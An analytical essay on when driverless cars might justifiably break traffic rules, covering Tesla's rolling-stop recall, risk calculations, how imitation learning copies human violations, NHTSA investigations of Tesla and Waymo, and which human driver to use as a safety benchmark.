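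Entering late is therefore much harder to justify for a machine than for a person. Ice or a tailgating lorry might still occasionally justify it. But if a fleet regularly enters a few tenths of a second after the light turns red on dry roads, its planner is probably giving progress too much weight. Such entries aren't necessarily very dangerous, since many signals briefly hold every direction on red while the junction clears, but they are easy to avoid.

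### Tesla's rolling stop and its recall

Tesla's rolling-stop function worked only if the driver selected a driving profile that allowed it. The profiles were Chill, Average and Assertive. Motor Authority's *Tesla recalls almost 54,000 vehicles due to self-driving system that may disobey* says the function required Assertive, while The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* links it to Average as well.

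The other six conditions were careful. They included a top speed of 5.6 mph, a good enough view, and no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. In the FHWA recordings, human drivers never slowed below 6 mph in more than one in six crossings, and those crossings were on fast rural roads.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) dates the release to 20 October 2020. Some press reports say 2021, but the software's version number, 2020.40.4.10, fits the earlier year. The function appeared to break state laws, and attention on social media led NHTSA to ask about it, according to Insurance Journal. On 20 January 2022, the day after its second meeting with the agency, Tesla decided to issue the recall.

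NHTSA's published reasoning is short. *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign*, its letter to Tesla of 31 January 2022, says that failing to stop at a stop sign can raise the risk of a crash. It doesn't estimate by how much or discuss whether the seven conditions reduced the risk. Tesla accepted the same reasoning in its own filing. In *Important Safety Recall*, its notice to owners, Tesla says it has decided that the function is a safety defect, although it worked as the company's engineers intended.

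Tesla's filing with NHTSA covered 53,822 cars, and the company also recalled some Canadian cars. Tesla removed the rolling-stop function altogether, though it could have lowered the speed ceiling or added conditions instead. Owners received the new software over the air. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* says that later releases of the beta software would also leave the function out.

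Tesla's report of no known crashes or injuries is mildly reassuring, but how much so depends on the number of rolls, which Tesla's recall documents don't give. Suppose each car rolled through one stop sign a day for 100 days, or 5.4 million rolls in all. When something happens zero times in N attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3 in N, which here means fewer than about one crash per 1.8 million rolls. Each car also had a driver who was supposed to brake if the software made a mistake, so a driverless car might have had a worse record. The evidence also covers only all-way stop signs, not red lights.

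### Stopping from 5.6 mph

At 5.6 mph, Tesla's ceiling, a car covers 8.2 feet per second. With the same comfortable braking as before, a driver who takes a second to react needs 11.6 feet to stop, roughly the width of a crosswalk. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs 5.8 feet. In the FHWA recordings, the median lowest speed was 4 mph when there was no other traffic, and a person rolling at that speed needs 7.6 feet. A driverless car at Tesla's ceiling could therefore stop in less space than a typical human rolling more slowly. At the 2 mph that Musk described, it would need 1.3 feet.

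A full stop also changes the car's speed less than one might expect. A car that halts at the line and then pulls away gently, at 5 feet per second squared, is back at 5.6 mph within 7 feet. The stop mainly gives the car more time to detect someone, or them more time to notice the car. With a half-second halt, the car takes about 1.7 seconds longer to pass the line than if it had rolled.

Human drivers who roll make up for some of this by looking earlier. In the FHWA study, they spent 74.5% of the time before reaching their lowest speed scanning the intersecting road, compared with 39.2% for drivers who stopped fully. Looking early works on an open rural road, but on a street lined with parked vans, even a driverless car sees very little that way.

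### The cyclist the car doesn't detect

Quick reactions are useless if the car never detects the cyclist. Tesla's conditions don't help either, because a car that has missed a cyclist has, as far as its software can tell, met the condition that no cyclist is nearby. Most of the remaining danger at a quiet all-way stop is the chance of missing someone. The expected harm from one roll is

harm = c × m × s × H

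Here c is the chance that a cyclist or pedestrian is about to cross the car's path, m is the chance that the car fails to detect them in time, s is the chance that a full stop would have prevented the collision, and H is the healthy life lost in an average collision.

Nobody has published good values for these, so this example assumes that c is one in 100, s is one in two, and each roll saves two seconds. It also assumes that H is six months, an average over many bruises and a few deaths and disabling injuries. Suppose the fleet from the school-bus case drives two million miles a week and comes to two stop signs per mile, and a quarter of those stop signs meet conditions like Tesla's. The fleet would roll through 52 million stop signs a year and save 3.3 years of people's time in total.

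| Chance of missing the person (m) | Extra collisions a year | Healthy life lost a year | Time saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 26 | 13 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 in 39,000 | 6.7 | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.6 | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.26 | 0.13 years | 3.3 years |

On these assumptions, rolling is worth it if fewer than about one person in 39,000 goes undetected. Fleet size doesn't change this break-even point, because collisions and time saved both grow in proportion to the number of cars.

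The value of s is especially uncertain. Waiting another 1.7 seconds may well bring a cyclist hidden behind a van into view, but if low sun has blinded the camera, the car may miss them just as easily while standing still. If a full stop prevents only one collision in ten, the car could miss one person in 7,900 and still break even.

The calculation also offsets a cyclist's broken leg against the two seconds a passenger saves, though the cyclist gains nothing when the car rolls through the light. A regulator might reasonably give harm to people outside the car ten times as much weight, which would tighten the limit to about one in 390,000.

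A single average for m also hides how much the risk varies with conditions. Suppose the car fails to detect one person in a million in good conditions but one in 1,000 in glare or heavy rain, and that 1% of its rolls happen in glare or heavy rain. The average is then about one in 91,000, which passes the first test, but that 1% of rolls causes about nine-tenths of the harm. Forbidding those rolls would remove most of the danger and add almost no delay. This is a good argument for strict visibility conditions, provided the car can detect when its own view is poor.

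A company couldn't settle the matter with a short trial. The break-even point is one extra collision per 7.9 million rolls. By the rule used for Tesla's record, the company would need about 24 million rolls without a collision to be confident that rolling causes fewer than that, which would take the whole fleet more than five months. It would run that test on people who hadn't agreed to take part. The company could first narrow the range with simulation and recorded near-misses, and it could measure how often its cars fail to detect cyclists while the cars still stop at every sign.

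### Why the stop-sign figures don't apply to a red light

At an all-way stop, a driverless car's mistake usually leads to a serious crash with another car only if the other driver also runs their stop sign at speed. A driverless car that drives straight across an established red can cause a serious crash even if the other driver does nothing wrong.

Suppose a driverless car waits at a red light, decides the road is clear and pulls away at 5 feet per second squared. A 20-foot car needs 4.9 seconds to clear a 40-foot junction. A driver coming through on green at 45 mph covers 323 feet in that time. The driverless car would have to confirm that nothing was approaching within that distance on either side, and at many city corners a building blocks the view well short of that.

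The stop-sign calculation can be repeated for a red light with more pessimistic assumptions. Assume that a conflicting road user is present one time in ten, since cities put signals where there is traffic, that stopping would always prevent the crash, and that one crash in ten kills someone with 40 years left to live. Even if each crossing saves a full minute, the car can miss at most one road user in 210,000 before the expected loss of life outweighs the time saved. That limit is more than five times as strict as the one for the stop sign, although the car saves 30 times as much time. The assumptions could be milder at a junction that the car could be sure was deserted.

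A rolling right turn on red is slow, like a roll through a stop sign, but pedestrians may be crossing in front of the car on a walk signal. If that raises c to one in ten and the other stop-sign inputs stay the same, the car can miss only about one person in 390,000. The violation counts above don't list this turn separately, and Tesla's function didn't include it, so its danger is the least well measured.

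## Whether a car can copy good habits without the dangerous ones

Whether it is safe to roll through a stop sign depends on the driver's judgement, and developers who use imitation learning take some of a car's judgement from recordings of people driving. In these recordings, people start promptly and leave courteous gaps, which almost everyone wants a driverless car to copy, but they also skip stops and speed. Developers have several ways to keep the good habits without the violations, but none is complete.

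### How a system learns to roll

Training starts with a log of human driving, cut into short moments. For each moment, the log holds the scene (the road layout, the signals, and the position and speed of everyone nearby) and what the driver did next. A neural network takes in the scene and gives a probability to each action open to the car. At first these are little better than guesses. Training then adjusts the network slightly, over and over, to raise the probability it gives to whatever the human did. In symbols, it maximises

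ln p(action 1 | scene 1) + ln p(action 2 | scene 2) + …

where p(action | scene) is the probability the network gave to the human's action. The logarithm, ln, makes confident mistakes expensive. Giving the human's action a probability of one in two costs 0.7 points, while giving it one in 100 costs 4.6.

Suppose 100 logged drivers reached the same quiet all-way stop, and 95 rolled through while five stopped. If the network cannot distinguish the scenes, it has to give rolling the same probability, p, in all of them. Its score is then 95 ln p + 5 ln(1 − p), which is −69.3 when p is 0.5, −19.9 when p is 0.95 and −24.0 when p is 0.99. The score is highest when p is exactly 0.95, the share of drivers who rolled.

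Even when training works as designed, the car learns to roll, and its exact behavior depends on how it turns probabilities into movement. If it always takes the most likely action, it rolls every time, so it breaks the rule more often than the people it learned from. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it rolls 95 times in 100. Some systems predict a speed instead, and a common way of training them pulls the prediction toward the average. If 95 drivers crossed the line at 4 mph and the other five stopped, the car would still roll, at 3.8 mph, a speed none of the drivers chose.

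Real drivers are less uniform. In the federal recordings from rural junctions, drivers stopped fully in 49.7% of crossings, so rolling would be the most likely action by less than one percentage point. In the Connecticut footage, only about 24% stopped. Two companies with identical software could produce cars with different habits because they recorded drivers in different places.

### What a recording leaves out

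A driver may roll because she can see over a low hedge that the cross street is empty for 100 metres. The log records the roll but not where she looked or what she concluded. If the network never learns that the hedge's height matters, it may roll just as readily at a corner with a tall one.

More recordings don't always fix this, because a system can often predict the human's action from the wrong clue, a problem researchers call causal confusion. Drivers waiting at a red light move off when it turns green, and the car in the next lane usually moves off at the same moment. If that happened in 980 of 1,000 recorded starts, the rule "go when the car in the next lane goes" would be right 98% of the time, and a nearby car is easier to see than a distant light. The mistake would show only when that car had its own green arrow or ran the light.

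A related difficulty is that the same driver may make different decisions in the same situation, according to a 2025 simulator study by Wang and colleagues. They argue that methods that imitate behaviour carry over poorly to new settings, and that developers need to work out what influenced a decision and why.

This matters more for violations than for ordinary driving, because people don't roll through stops at random. In the earlier study of rural junctions, drivers at all-way stops were far more likely to stop or slow properly when someone was on another approach. A system that learned how often people roll through but not under what conditions would be more dangerous than the drivers it copied.

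### Choosing the examples

The obvious remedy is to train the system only on good driving. Tesla tried this, according to *Good robots must not be made to learn from bad human habits*, a late 2023 Financial Times column by Gillian Tett, reprinted by Today in the Markets. Tesla first tried to build its software from preset rules, then switched to training it on human driving, apparently using 10 million video clips from customers' cars. Employees graded the clips, and Daval Shroff, a Tesla official, told Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson that the company used only those "from humans when they handled a situation well".

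That doesn't define what counts as handling a situation well. A grader looking for smooth, considerate driving might approve a careful roll at 2 mph. Tesla could easily have caught those clips by checking whether the car's recorded speed reached zero, but it couldn't tell from a speed record whether the driver had a good reason for what they did.

Tett mentions reports that Teslas were increasingly creeping across stop signs as humans do, and notes that Musk had to intervene during a live-streamed drive in August 2023 to stop his car jumping a red light. Badly chosen training clips or a misread signal might explain either, but the column has no evidence about the cause. Tett contrasts Tesla with Waymo, whose system was then built, roughly speaking, on preset principles. Tett points out that a regulator with access to the code can in theory inspect written rules, whereas even the developer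 finds it hard to predict the effects of imitating people.

In the example of 100 drivers, keeping only the full stops also discards 95% of the clips, including any in which the driver rolled through the stop sign but then gave way properly to a cyclist. A developer can instead keep every clip and give the full stops more weight. If each full stop counts w times as much as a roll, the network's best-fitting probability of rolling becomes 95 ÷ (95 + 5w).

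| Weight on each full stop (w) | Probability given to rolling | Likeliest action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Roll |
| 10 | 66% | Roll |
| 20 | 49% | Stop |
| 100 | 16% | Stop |
| 1,881 | 1% | Stop |

A weight of 20 is enough if the car always takes the likeliest action. If it picks at random, the developer needs a weight of 1,881 to reduce the rolls to one in 100, and the five drivers then count as much as 9,405. The weighting also amplifies anything else the five have in common. If all five stopped because a child was standing at the kerb, the network may learn to stop for children at the kerb and keep rolling when nobody is there, because the log contains no full stops at an empty junction to give extra weight to.

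### Measuring how far drivers bend the rules

Before choosing examples, a developer would want to know how much rule-bending the recordings contain. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) measured this in a dataset that Waymo published for researchers, with 103,354 twenty-second recordings from six American cities. The study scored drivers from 0 to 1 on two rules.

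The first score divides the gap to the vehicle ahead by the distance the driver would cover in three seconds. The average was 0.867, which at 30 mph means a gap of about 114 feet instead of the full 132. A little over half the drivers kept the full distance throughout, and almost 80% scored at least 0.75. The speeding score is the limit divided by the car's speed, and it averaged 0.967. More than 60% of the scores showed no speeding, and very few fell below 0.75, the score for driving a third over the limit.

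Drivers look more law-abiding in these averages than in the stop-sign counts, but the study didn't measure behavior at stop signs or red lights. Its speed figures exclude cars traveling below 80% of the limit, to leave out parked and queuing cars, but this also removes most cars slowing for a junction. The three-second gap is a recommendation in the United States rather than a fixed legal minimum, so many of the deviations broke no law.

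Bogdoll and colleagues want planners to use such figures because existing rule-based methods let a car deviate from a rule but leave the user to choose how far. I don't think a frequency can settle how far a car should deviate. It shows what drivers commonly do, and if nearly half of them follow too closely, that is a reason to correct the training data rather than widen the tolerance. The figures are more useful as a warning about what a system will learn if nobody intervenes. The dataset also contains errors, such as overlapping vehicles, which a network trained on it would learn from too.

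A small majority of drivers kept the full gap, so a system that always copied the most common behavior might follow at a safer distance than the average driver. It would also exaggerate a bad habit if most drivers had it.

### Practice with penalties

In reinforcement learning, the system practises, usually in a simulator, and receives a score for what it does. The developer can subtract points for crossing a stop line without halting. A common approach starts with the system that imitates people and lets it depart from their habits only as far as the points justify. If k is the net penalty for rolling, after crediting the seconds saved, the example of 100 drivers gives

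odds of rolling = (95 ÷ 5) × e^(−k)

With no penalty, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of rolling. A penalty of 3 makes them about even, and a penalty of 8 reduces rolling to about one stop in 160. The odds never reach zero, however large the penalty, so a car that picks at random according to these odds would still roll occasionally.

What the car learns then depends on what the penalty measures. If the car is penalised only for failing to stop within ten metres of the line, it may learn to stop behind a parked van, where its view is blocked, and then roll across the line. It can also learn to rely on the simulator's pedestrians, who may be more careful than real ones.

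Wang and colleagues built a planner that is scored on safety, efficiency, comfort and compliance with social norms. To score compliance, they assign each road user an area of road by right of way and penalise the planner for intruding on it. The planner kept longer gaps at a slightly higher speed, and it cut average acceleration by 23.5% and the average rate of turning by 60.5%. These are good results for smooth and considerate driving, but they don't measure how often the planner obeyed a signal. A right-of-way penalty presumably wouldn't teach a car to stop at an empty junction either, because there are no other road users to intrude on.

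### A separate check on the planned path

A developer can also leave the learned system unchanged and have a separate program check its plans. The learned system proposes several paths, such as rolling through at 4 mph or stopping and then going. That program rejects any path that crosses the stop line without stopping first, and the car follows the best remaining one. This works no matter how many drivers in the recordings rolled through, and an outsider can read the rule.

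The checker depends on accurate information, though. If the cameras mistake a red light for a green one, a path through the junction passes the check. A map that lists every stop sign gives some protection against missing one, but it can't show a light's current colour. The checker also needs exceptions for police officers and emergencies, which brings back the problem of ranking the rules.

Once the checker has made the car stop, the learned system may be poor at deciding when to set off if most drivers in the recordings rolled, because the recordings would then contain few cars standing still at the line. The car could end up hesitating, which drivers complain about. The developer would have to add examples of good departures from a full stop, so the check reduces the need for better training data without removing it.

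### Tesla's red-light investigation

Whatever mix of these methods a company uses, its cars would need to judge correctly when breaking a rule is safe. Recent American investigations and recalls give some evidence about whether they can, although few establish why the software acted as it did.

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened the Tesla investigation on 7 October 2025. The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries but no deaths. Four of the six red-light crashes injured someone. Many of the other reports describe cars entering oncoming lanes or going straight from a turn-only lane. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem at the junction in Joppa, Maryland.

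The cause is unknown. At least some of the cars stopped completely before driving into the junction on red. People who have stopped for a red light usually wait for the green, so this doesn't look like a copied rolling stop. The software might have read a signal meant for another lane or followed a neighbouring car. Both explanations fit, but there is no direct evidence for either.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a December letter to Tesla, raised the total to 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 company reports and four media reports. NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, that includes how the software read the signal, whether that reading was accurate, and what the car planned to do. A log showing a green light when the real one was red would point to a misreading, while a log showing a red light and a plan to proceed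 would point to the planner. NHTSA also asked how many miles the cars had driven with the software switched on, which is needed to turn the 80 reports into a rate.

The red-light investigation still appears to be open. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* lists it as active, and Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, reported that it was running separately when NHTSA upgraded another inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026. That step often comes before a decision on a recall. The upgraded inquiry concerns how the software copes with poor visibility. It covers about 3.2 million cars, according to CarPro's *Feds Upgrade Probe Of Tesla Self-Driving System* (2026), and NHTSA lists nine incidents in it, one of them fatal.

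### The fatal crash in Buena Vista

On the evening of 6 July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The crash killed the Civic's driver, Stephen Field, 82, and injured all four people in the Tesla. Local reports didn't mention automation, but Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report Tesla filed with the federal government, which lists the car's driver assistance as "Verified Engaged".

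That doesn't establish what went wrong. Carmakers must report a crash if such a system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and the public record doesn't show whether this car was using Full Self-Driving or Tesla's simpler Autopilot. Basic Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and away from the vehicle ahead but isn't designed to stop for stop signs. If the car was using Autopilot, the software may have worked as designed while the driver failed to brake. If it was using Full Self-Driving, the software probably missed the sign or planned badly, unless the driver overrode it. There is no evidence that the car had learned to run the sign from human drivers.

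The red-light investigation counted no deaths when it opened three months later, so it evidently didn't include this crash. A count of violations can omit even a fatal one if the first reports describe it as ordinary human error.

### Waymo's school buses

Waymo's filings indicate that the school-bus fault of autumn 2025 was a mistake. A new prediction method caused some cars to determine incorrectly that they were blocking the bus. According to NHTSA's recall record, the car in the first known case slowed to 5 mph for the bus, then carried on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating why such incidents were becoming more common.

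According to Waymo's filing, the car's software wrongly predicted what the bus needed. Nothing in the filing suggests that the car was copying drivers who ignore stop arms, though the prediction method may itself have learned from recorded traffic. Someone who saw only the video might reasonably suspect imitation, because human drivers pass stopped school buses millions of times a year.

The fix didn't end the problem. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. The Austin school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations.

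At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a human remote assistant gave a wrong answer, and the car went ahead even though its own cameras could have contradicted that answer, since the NTSB reports clear weather and daylight. The causes of the other incidents are unknown, and the query is partly meant to find them.

### Closed lanes and hand signals

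Waymo had trouble with freeway closures well before the recalls of November 2026. According to NHTSA's record of the earlier recall, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix that April, and seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software to give construction zones more priority over other hazards, and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

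The eleven further closed-lane incidents that Rivers reports happened that autumn. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and on 18 November Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide. It filed a recall the next day and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

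Waymo says the spring incidents were mistakes. It has described the autumn ones only as "unusual circumstances", so their precise cause is unknown. The precise cause is also unknown for the car that tried to pass the police roadblock, but it is unlikely to have been imitating human drivers since, as Hogan observes, other drivers wouldn't go past a police car in that situation.

The recall over hand signals followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo was obeying an officer directing traffic when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A person who loses sight of an officer behind a passing lorry knows the officer is still there and the instruction still holds. The software apparently failed to carry the instruction over. This was also a mistake, and Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

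### Whether a present system could judge a safe violation

In the school-bus and spring freeway cases, the software seems to have broken the rule for a reason. It drove away from the bus to get out of its way, and it may have entered closed lanes to avoid other hazards. Someone had decided that these were good reasons in general, but the software applied them in the wrong situations. These cases give little support for letting present systems make broad exceptions, particularly as Waymo twice thought it had fixed a problem that then came back.

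The published incidents are much weaker evidence about a slow roll at an empty all-way stop. There, the car has to detect every person and vehicle nearby, but it doesn't have to interpret signals from a bus or an officer. Waymo says its cars could still detect people and vehicles while they were passing school buses. The published incidents also include only failures, so they don't show how many buses and closed lanes the cars handled properly.

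A company could test its cars' judgement without letting them roll. The cars would stop at every sign while the software recorded when it would have rolled, and reviewers would check whether it had missed anyone. Under the assumptions above for a fleet driving two million miles a week, about a million stops a week would qualify for a roll, and a person would be about to cross at 10,000 of them. In the earlier calculation, rolling broke even if the car missed one such person in 39,000. To be 95% confident that its cars miss fewer than that, the company would need about 117,000 of these encounters without a miss, which would take roughly twelve weeks.

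The test would miss any cyclist the sensors didn't detect, because that cyclist wouldn't appear in the car's own record. Reviewers would need an independent view, such as a camera at the junction, for at least a sample of the stops. The result would also apply only to the version of the software that the company tested. Waymo's cars had the feature for keeping out of the way of buses before August 2025, but it caused this fault only after an update to another part of the system.

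## Which human driver to compare with: average, sober or impaired

Companies and regulators more often judge how a driverless car should drive by comparing it with a human driver than by weighing the seconds saved against the injuries caused. The answer depends on which human they choose. The average includes drunk drivers. Sober drivers still get tired, check their phones and roll through stop signs, and no real driver pays attention all the time.

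### The traffic stop in San Bruno

Early on Saturday 27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, were looking for drunk drivers when a car made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and found a Waymo with nobody at the wheel (Newsday, 2025). The officers wrote no ticket because at the time they could cite only a human for a moving violation. They told the company about the "glitch" and hoped reprogramming would prevent more illegal moves.

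In *Cops see illegal U-turn ‘right in front of them’*, Sweeney (2025) reported Waymo's reply that its system is designed to follow the rules of the road and that the company was looking into the incident. Bindley gives the turn as an example of Waymos bending traffic laws, but neither the police nor the company suggested that anyone had designed the car to do it.

If a person had been driving, the officers would have had good reason to check for alcohol, because police associate what the Waymo did with drunk drivers. It's unclear how much that resemblance means.

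### What running a light reveals about the driver

NHTSA's booklet *The Visual Detection of DWI Motorists* (2010) lists 24 cues that help police spot people driving while impaired (DWI). Researchers narrowed these down from more than 100 in three field studies. According to the booklet, a driver who shows one of these cues has at least a 35% chance of having a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% or more, the legal limit in nearly every state. The chance is over 50% for weaving and at least 65% for weaving plus any other cue. Random stops at night find a drunk driver only about 3% of the time.

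The list includes illegal turns but not running a stop sign or a red light. *The Detection of DWI at BACs Below 0.10* (Stuster, 1997) describes the research behind the booklet. After each of 4,604 traffic stops in the final study, officers in eleven states recorded what they had seen and whether they had arrested the driver for impaired driving.

| What the officer saw | Stops | Arrests for impaired driving | Share |
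|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a stop sign or red light | 522 | 38 | 7% |
| Made an illegal turn | 57 | 11 | 19% |
| Drove 10 mph or more under the limit | 88 | 42 | 48% |
| Stopped in a lane for no apparent reason | 42 | 23 | 55% |
| Responded slowly, or not at all, to a signal or officer | 77 | 50 | 65% |
| Stopped too far away, too short or too jerkily | 42 | 29 | 69% |
| Anything at all | 4,604 | 574 | 12% |

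In the later round of stops, drivers who ran a sign or light were less likely to be drunk than the other drivers the officers stopped. In an earlier round of 5,091 stops, they were more likely to be drunk (6%, against 2.5% of all stops). Pooling the two rounds gives about 7% for both groups. The pooled figures mix towns that police their roads very differently, but they suggest that running a signal is almost no indication of whether a motorist is drunk. It seems to be a stronger indication for motorcyclists. In research published by NHTSA (1993), between 30% and 49% of riders who ran a light or sign were impaired.

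Illegal turns alone wouldn't have made the list either, since Stuster required a probability of 30%. They are on it because he combined them with improper turns, such as taking a corner too fast, and half the drivers who made improper turns were drunk.

So rolling through a stop sign is mainly a habit of sober people. This is compatible with Hu's finding that red-light runners in fatal crashes were more likely than the other drivers to be impaired. Even if alcohol has little to do with who runs a light, it may strongly affect which violations kill someone.

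The strongest cues in the table include several kinds of hesitation. An impaired driver may sit at a light long after it has turned green, or stop in the road for no visible reason. By this measure, the taxi in Deng and He's interviews that stopped in the middle of the road for a bag drove more like an impaired driver than a car that rolls through an empty junction does.

A cue can only raise or lower an officer's starting odds that a driver is drunk. In Stuster's data, an illegal turn multiplied those odds by about 1.7. For a car with no driver, the odds start at zero, so the turn leaves them at zero. Even in human drivers, the cues often have causes other than alcohol. One officer counted eleven cues, including swerving and almost hitting something, in a driver who was falling asleep. Another stopped someone for weaving and speeding who had been eating dinner at the wheel.

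A U-turn takes a car across oncoming traffic whether a drunk person, a sober person or a computer is driving. The danger of the San Bruno turn depended on how far the car could see, what was coming and how fast, but the published accounts don't include those details.

### How drunk drivers raise the average

In 2024, 11,904 Americans died in crashes involving at least one driver over the 0.08% limit, which was 30% of all road deaths, according to NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026). The agency stresses that alcohol didn't necessarily cause all of those crashes. Of the 13,500 drivers in fatal crashes who had any alcohol in their blood, 84% were at or above 0.08% and 56% were at or above 0.15%. These counts don't give the risk of crashing at each level, because they leave out drivers who had as much alcohol in their blood and didn't crash.

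An average human benchmark divides everyone's crashes by everyone's miles, so it includes these drivers. Removing them takes only a little algebra. Suppose all drivers together have A crashes per million miles, and impaired drivers account for a share s of the crashes and a share m of the miles. Everyone else then has a share 1 − s of the crashes in a share 1 − m of the miles, so

rate for the rest = A × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − m)

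One human benchmark used for driverless cars is 4.06 crashes per million miles. If impaired drivers cause 10% of crashes while driving 1% of the miles, the rate for everyone else is 4.06 × 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 3.69. The impaired drivers' rate would be 4.06 × 0.10 ÷ 0.01, or 40.6, which is eleven times as high.

The 1% share of miles is a guess, but the result hardly depends on it. If impaired drivers covered 3% of the miles, the rate for other drivers would be 3.77, and if they covered almost none it would be 3.65. Impaired drivers' share of crashes matters much more. The 10% used for that share happens to match Mueller and colleagues' figure for all incapacitated drivers, including those who were ill or asleep.

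NHTSA attributes $58 billion, or 17%, of the $340 billion that crashes cost the United States in 2019 to alcohol-impaired driving. Drunk drivers tend to have worse crashes, so their share of all crashes is probably lower, and 17% is a reasonable upper value for s. For fatal crashes, NHTSA reports the share of drivers who were impaired.

| Crashes counted | Impaired drivers' share of crashes (s) | Their share of miles (m) | Effect of leaving them out |
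|---|---|---|---|
| All, illustrative values | 10% | 1% (assumed) | 9% lower (3.69) |
| All, using the share of crash costs | 17% | 1% (assumed) | 16% lower (3.40) |
| Fatal, at any hour | 20% | 1% (assumed) | 19% lower |
| Fatal, 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. | 10% | 1% (assumed) | 9% lower |
| Fatal, 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. | 31% | 3% (random night stops) | 29% lower |

The table uses 20% for fatal crashes instead of the better-known 30%, which includes the deaths of sober people hit by drunk drivers. Those crashes belong in a sober driver's record, because sober drivers and driverless cars both have to share the road with drunk drivers.

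Excluding impaired drivers from the comparison matters most when a driverless car is only slightly better than average. A car with 3.8 crashes per million miles would beat the average driver but not the average sober one, while a car with two would easily beat both. The exclusion also matters more for deaths than for minor collisions, and more for a fleet that drives mainly at night.

### Whose driving the car replaces

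The average human driver is the right benchmark for predicting what would happen if driverless cars took over a random sample of human driving. That average includes drunk drivers, and driverless cars would prevent many of the crashes they cause. Leaving drunk drivers out of the benchmark would hide one of the main advantages of automation.

But people who take driverless taxis aren't a random sample. Suppose that on a Saturday night 5% of the miles a service replaces would otherwise have been driven drunk. With the illustrative rates above, the drivers it replaces would have had 0.05 × 40.6 + 0.95 × 3.69, or about 5.5 crashes per million miles. A service with five crashes per million miles would prevent crashes, even though it crashes more often than the average driver. If all its passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver, the same service would cause extra crashes.

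Comparing a driverless car with an impaired driver is sensible only for showing that a particular trip is safer than the alternative. Anyone choosing between a mediocre driverless taxi and driving home drunk should take the taxi, but a regulator can't use that comparison to judge whether the taxi drives well enough.

For that purpose, a sober benchmark is better than an average one. Every state already bans drunk driving, so a company shouldn't get credit for beating a benchmark that includes drunk drivers. But a sober benchmark is still fairly lenient, because it includes tired and distracted drivers, as well as alert ones who speed or roll through stop signs.

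### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. It requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, as Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues explain in a report for the UK's Department for Transport. Most drivers fall short of that standard at least some of the time.

A UN forum adopted a similar standard in June 2026, with support from the United States, China, Japan, Britain, Canada and the European Union (UN News, 2026). The January draft required automated systems to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" and be free from unreasonable safety risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers must also show that their cars comply with traffic rules, using simulation, track tests and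 trials on real roads. A company would therefore struggle to defend programming its cars to make rolling stops by arguing that careful drivers make them too.

The standard covers everything a driver does, including slowing down before anything has gone wrong. It also matches how people usually judge a crash, by asking what a good driver would have done. But reasonable people can disagree about the answer, especially once they know how the crash ended.

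Regulators have tried to define the standard precisely with formulas. An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157, contains two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested them in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. They concluded that such models need substantial improvement before regulations rely on them, and that the existing ones don't properly reflect how urgent a situation is. They want researchers to check the models against real near-crashes, such as when another car cuts in. Britain hasn't finished this work either. Csuvar and colleagues recommend spelling out how to measure careful and competent driving, and say more research is needed on how to explain the benchmark to the public.

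### Waymo's driver who never looks away

Waymo compares its cars with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the hazard, which it calls NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company uses this model. Engineers simulate how the Waymo software and the model driver would each respond to scenarios in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light at high speed. The software has to do at least as well as the model across each group of related scenarios, though not in every one.

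The model's reaction times come from recordings of everyday driving. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) says older methods tended to make people's reactions look too slow in emergencies that develop quickly and too fast in those that develop gradually. The model also has an advantage no person could have, because it tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever turned out best, while a real driver can choose only one.

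Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human drives as well as this model, since everyone looks away from the road sometimes. They cite research that reconstructed real fatal collisions and used the model in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, which reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Matching the model in an emergency is therefore much harder than matching the average driver.

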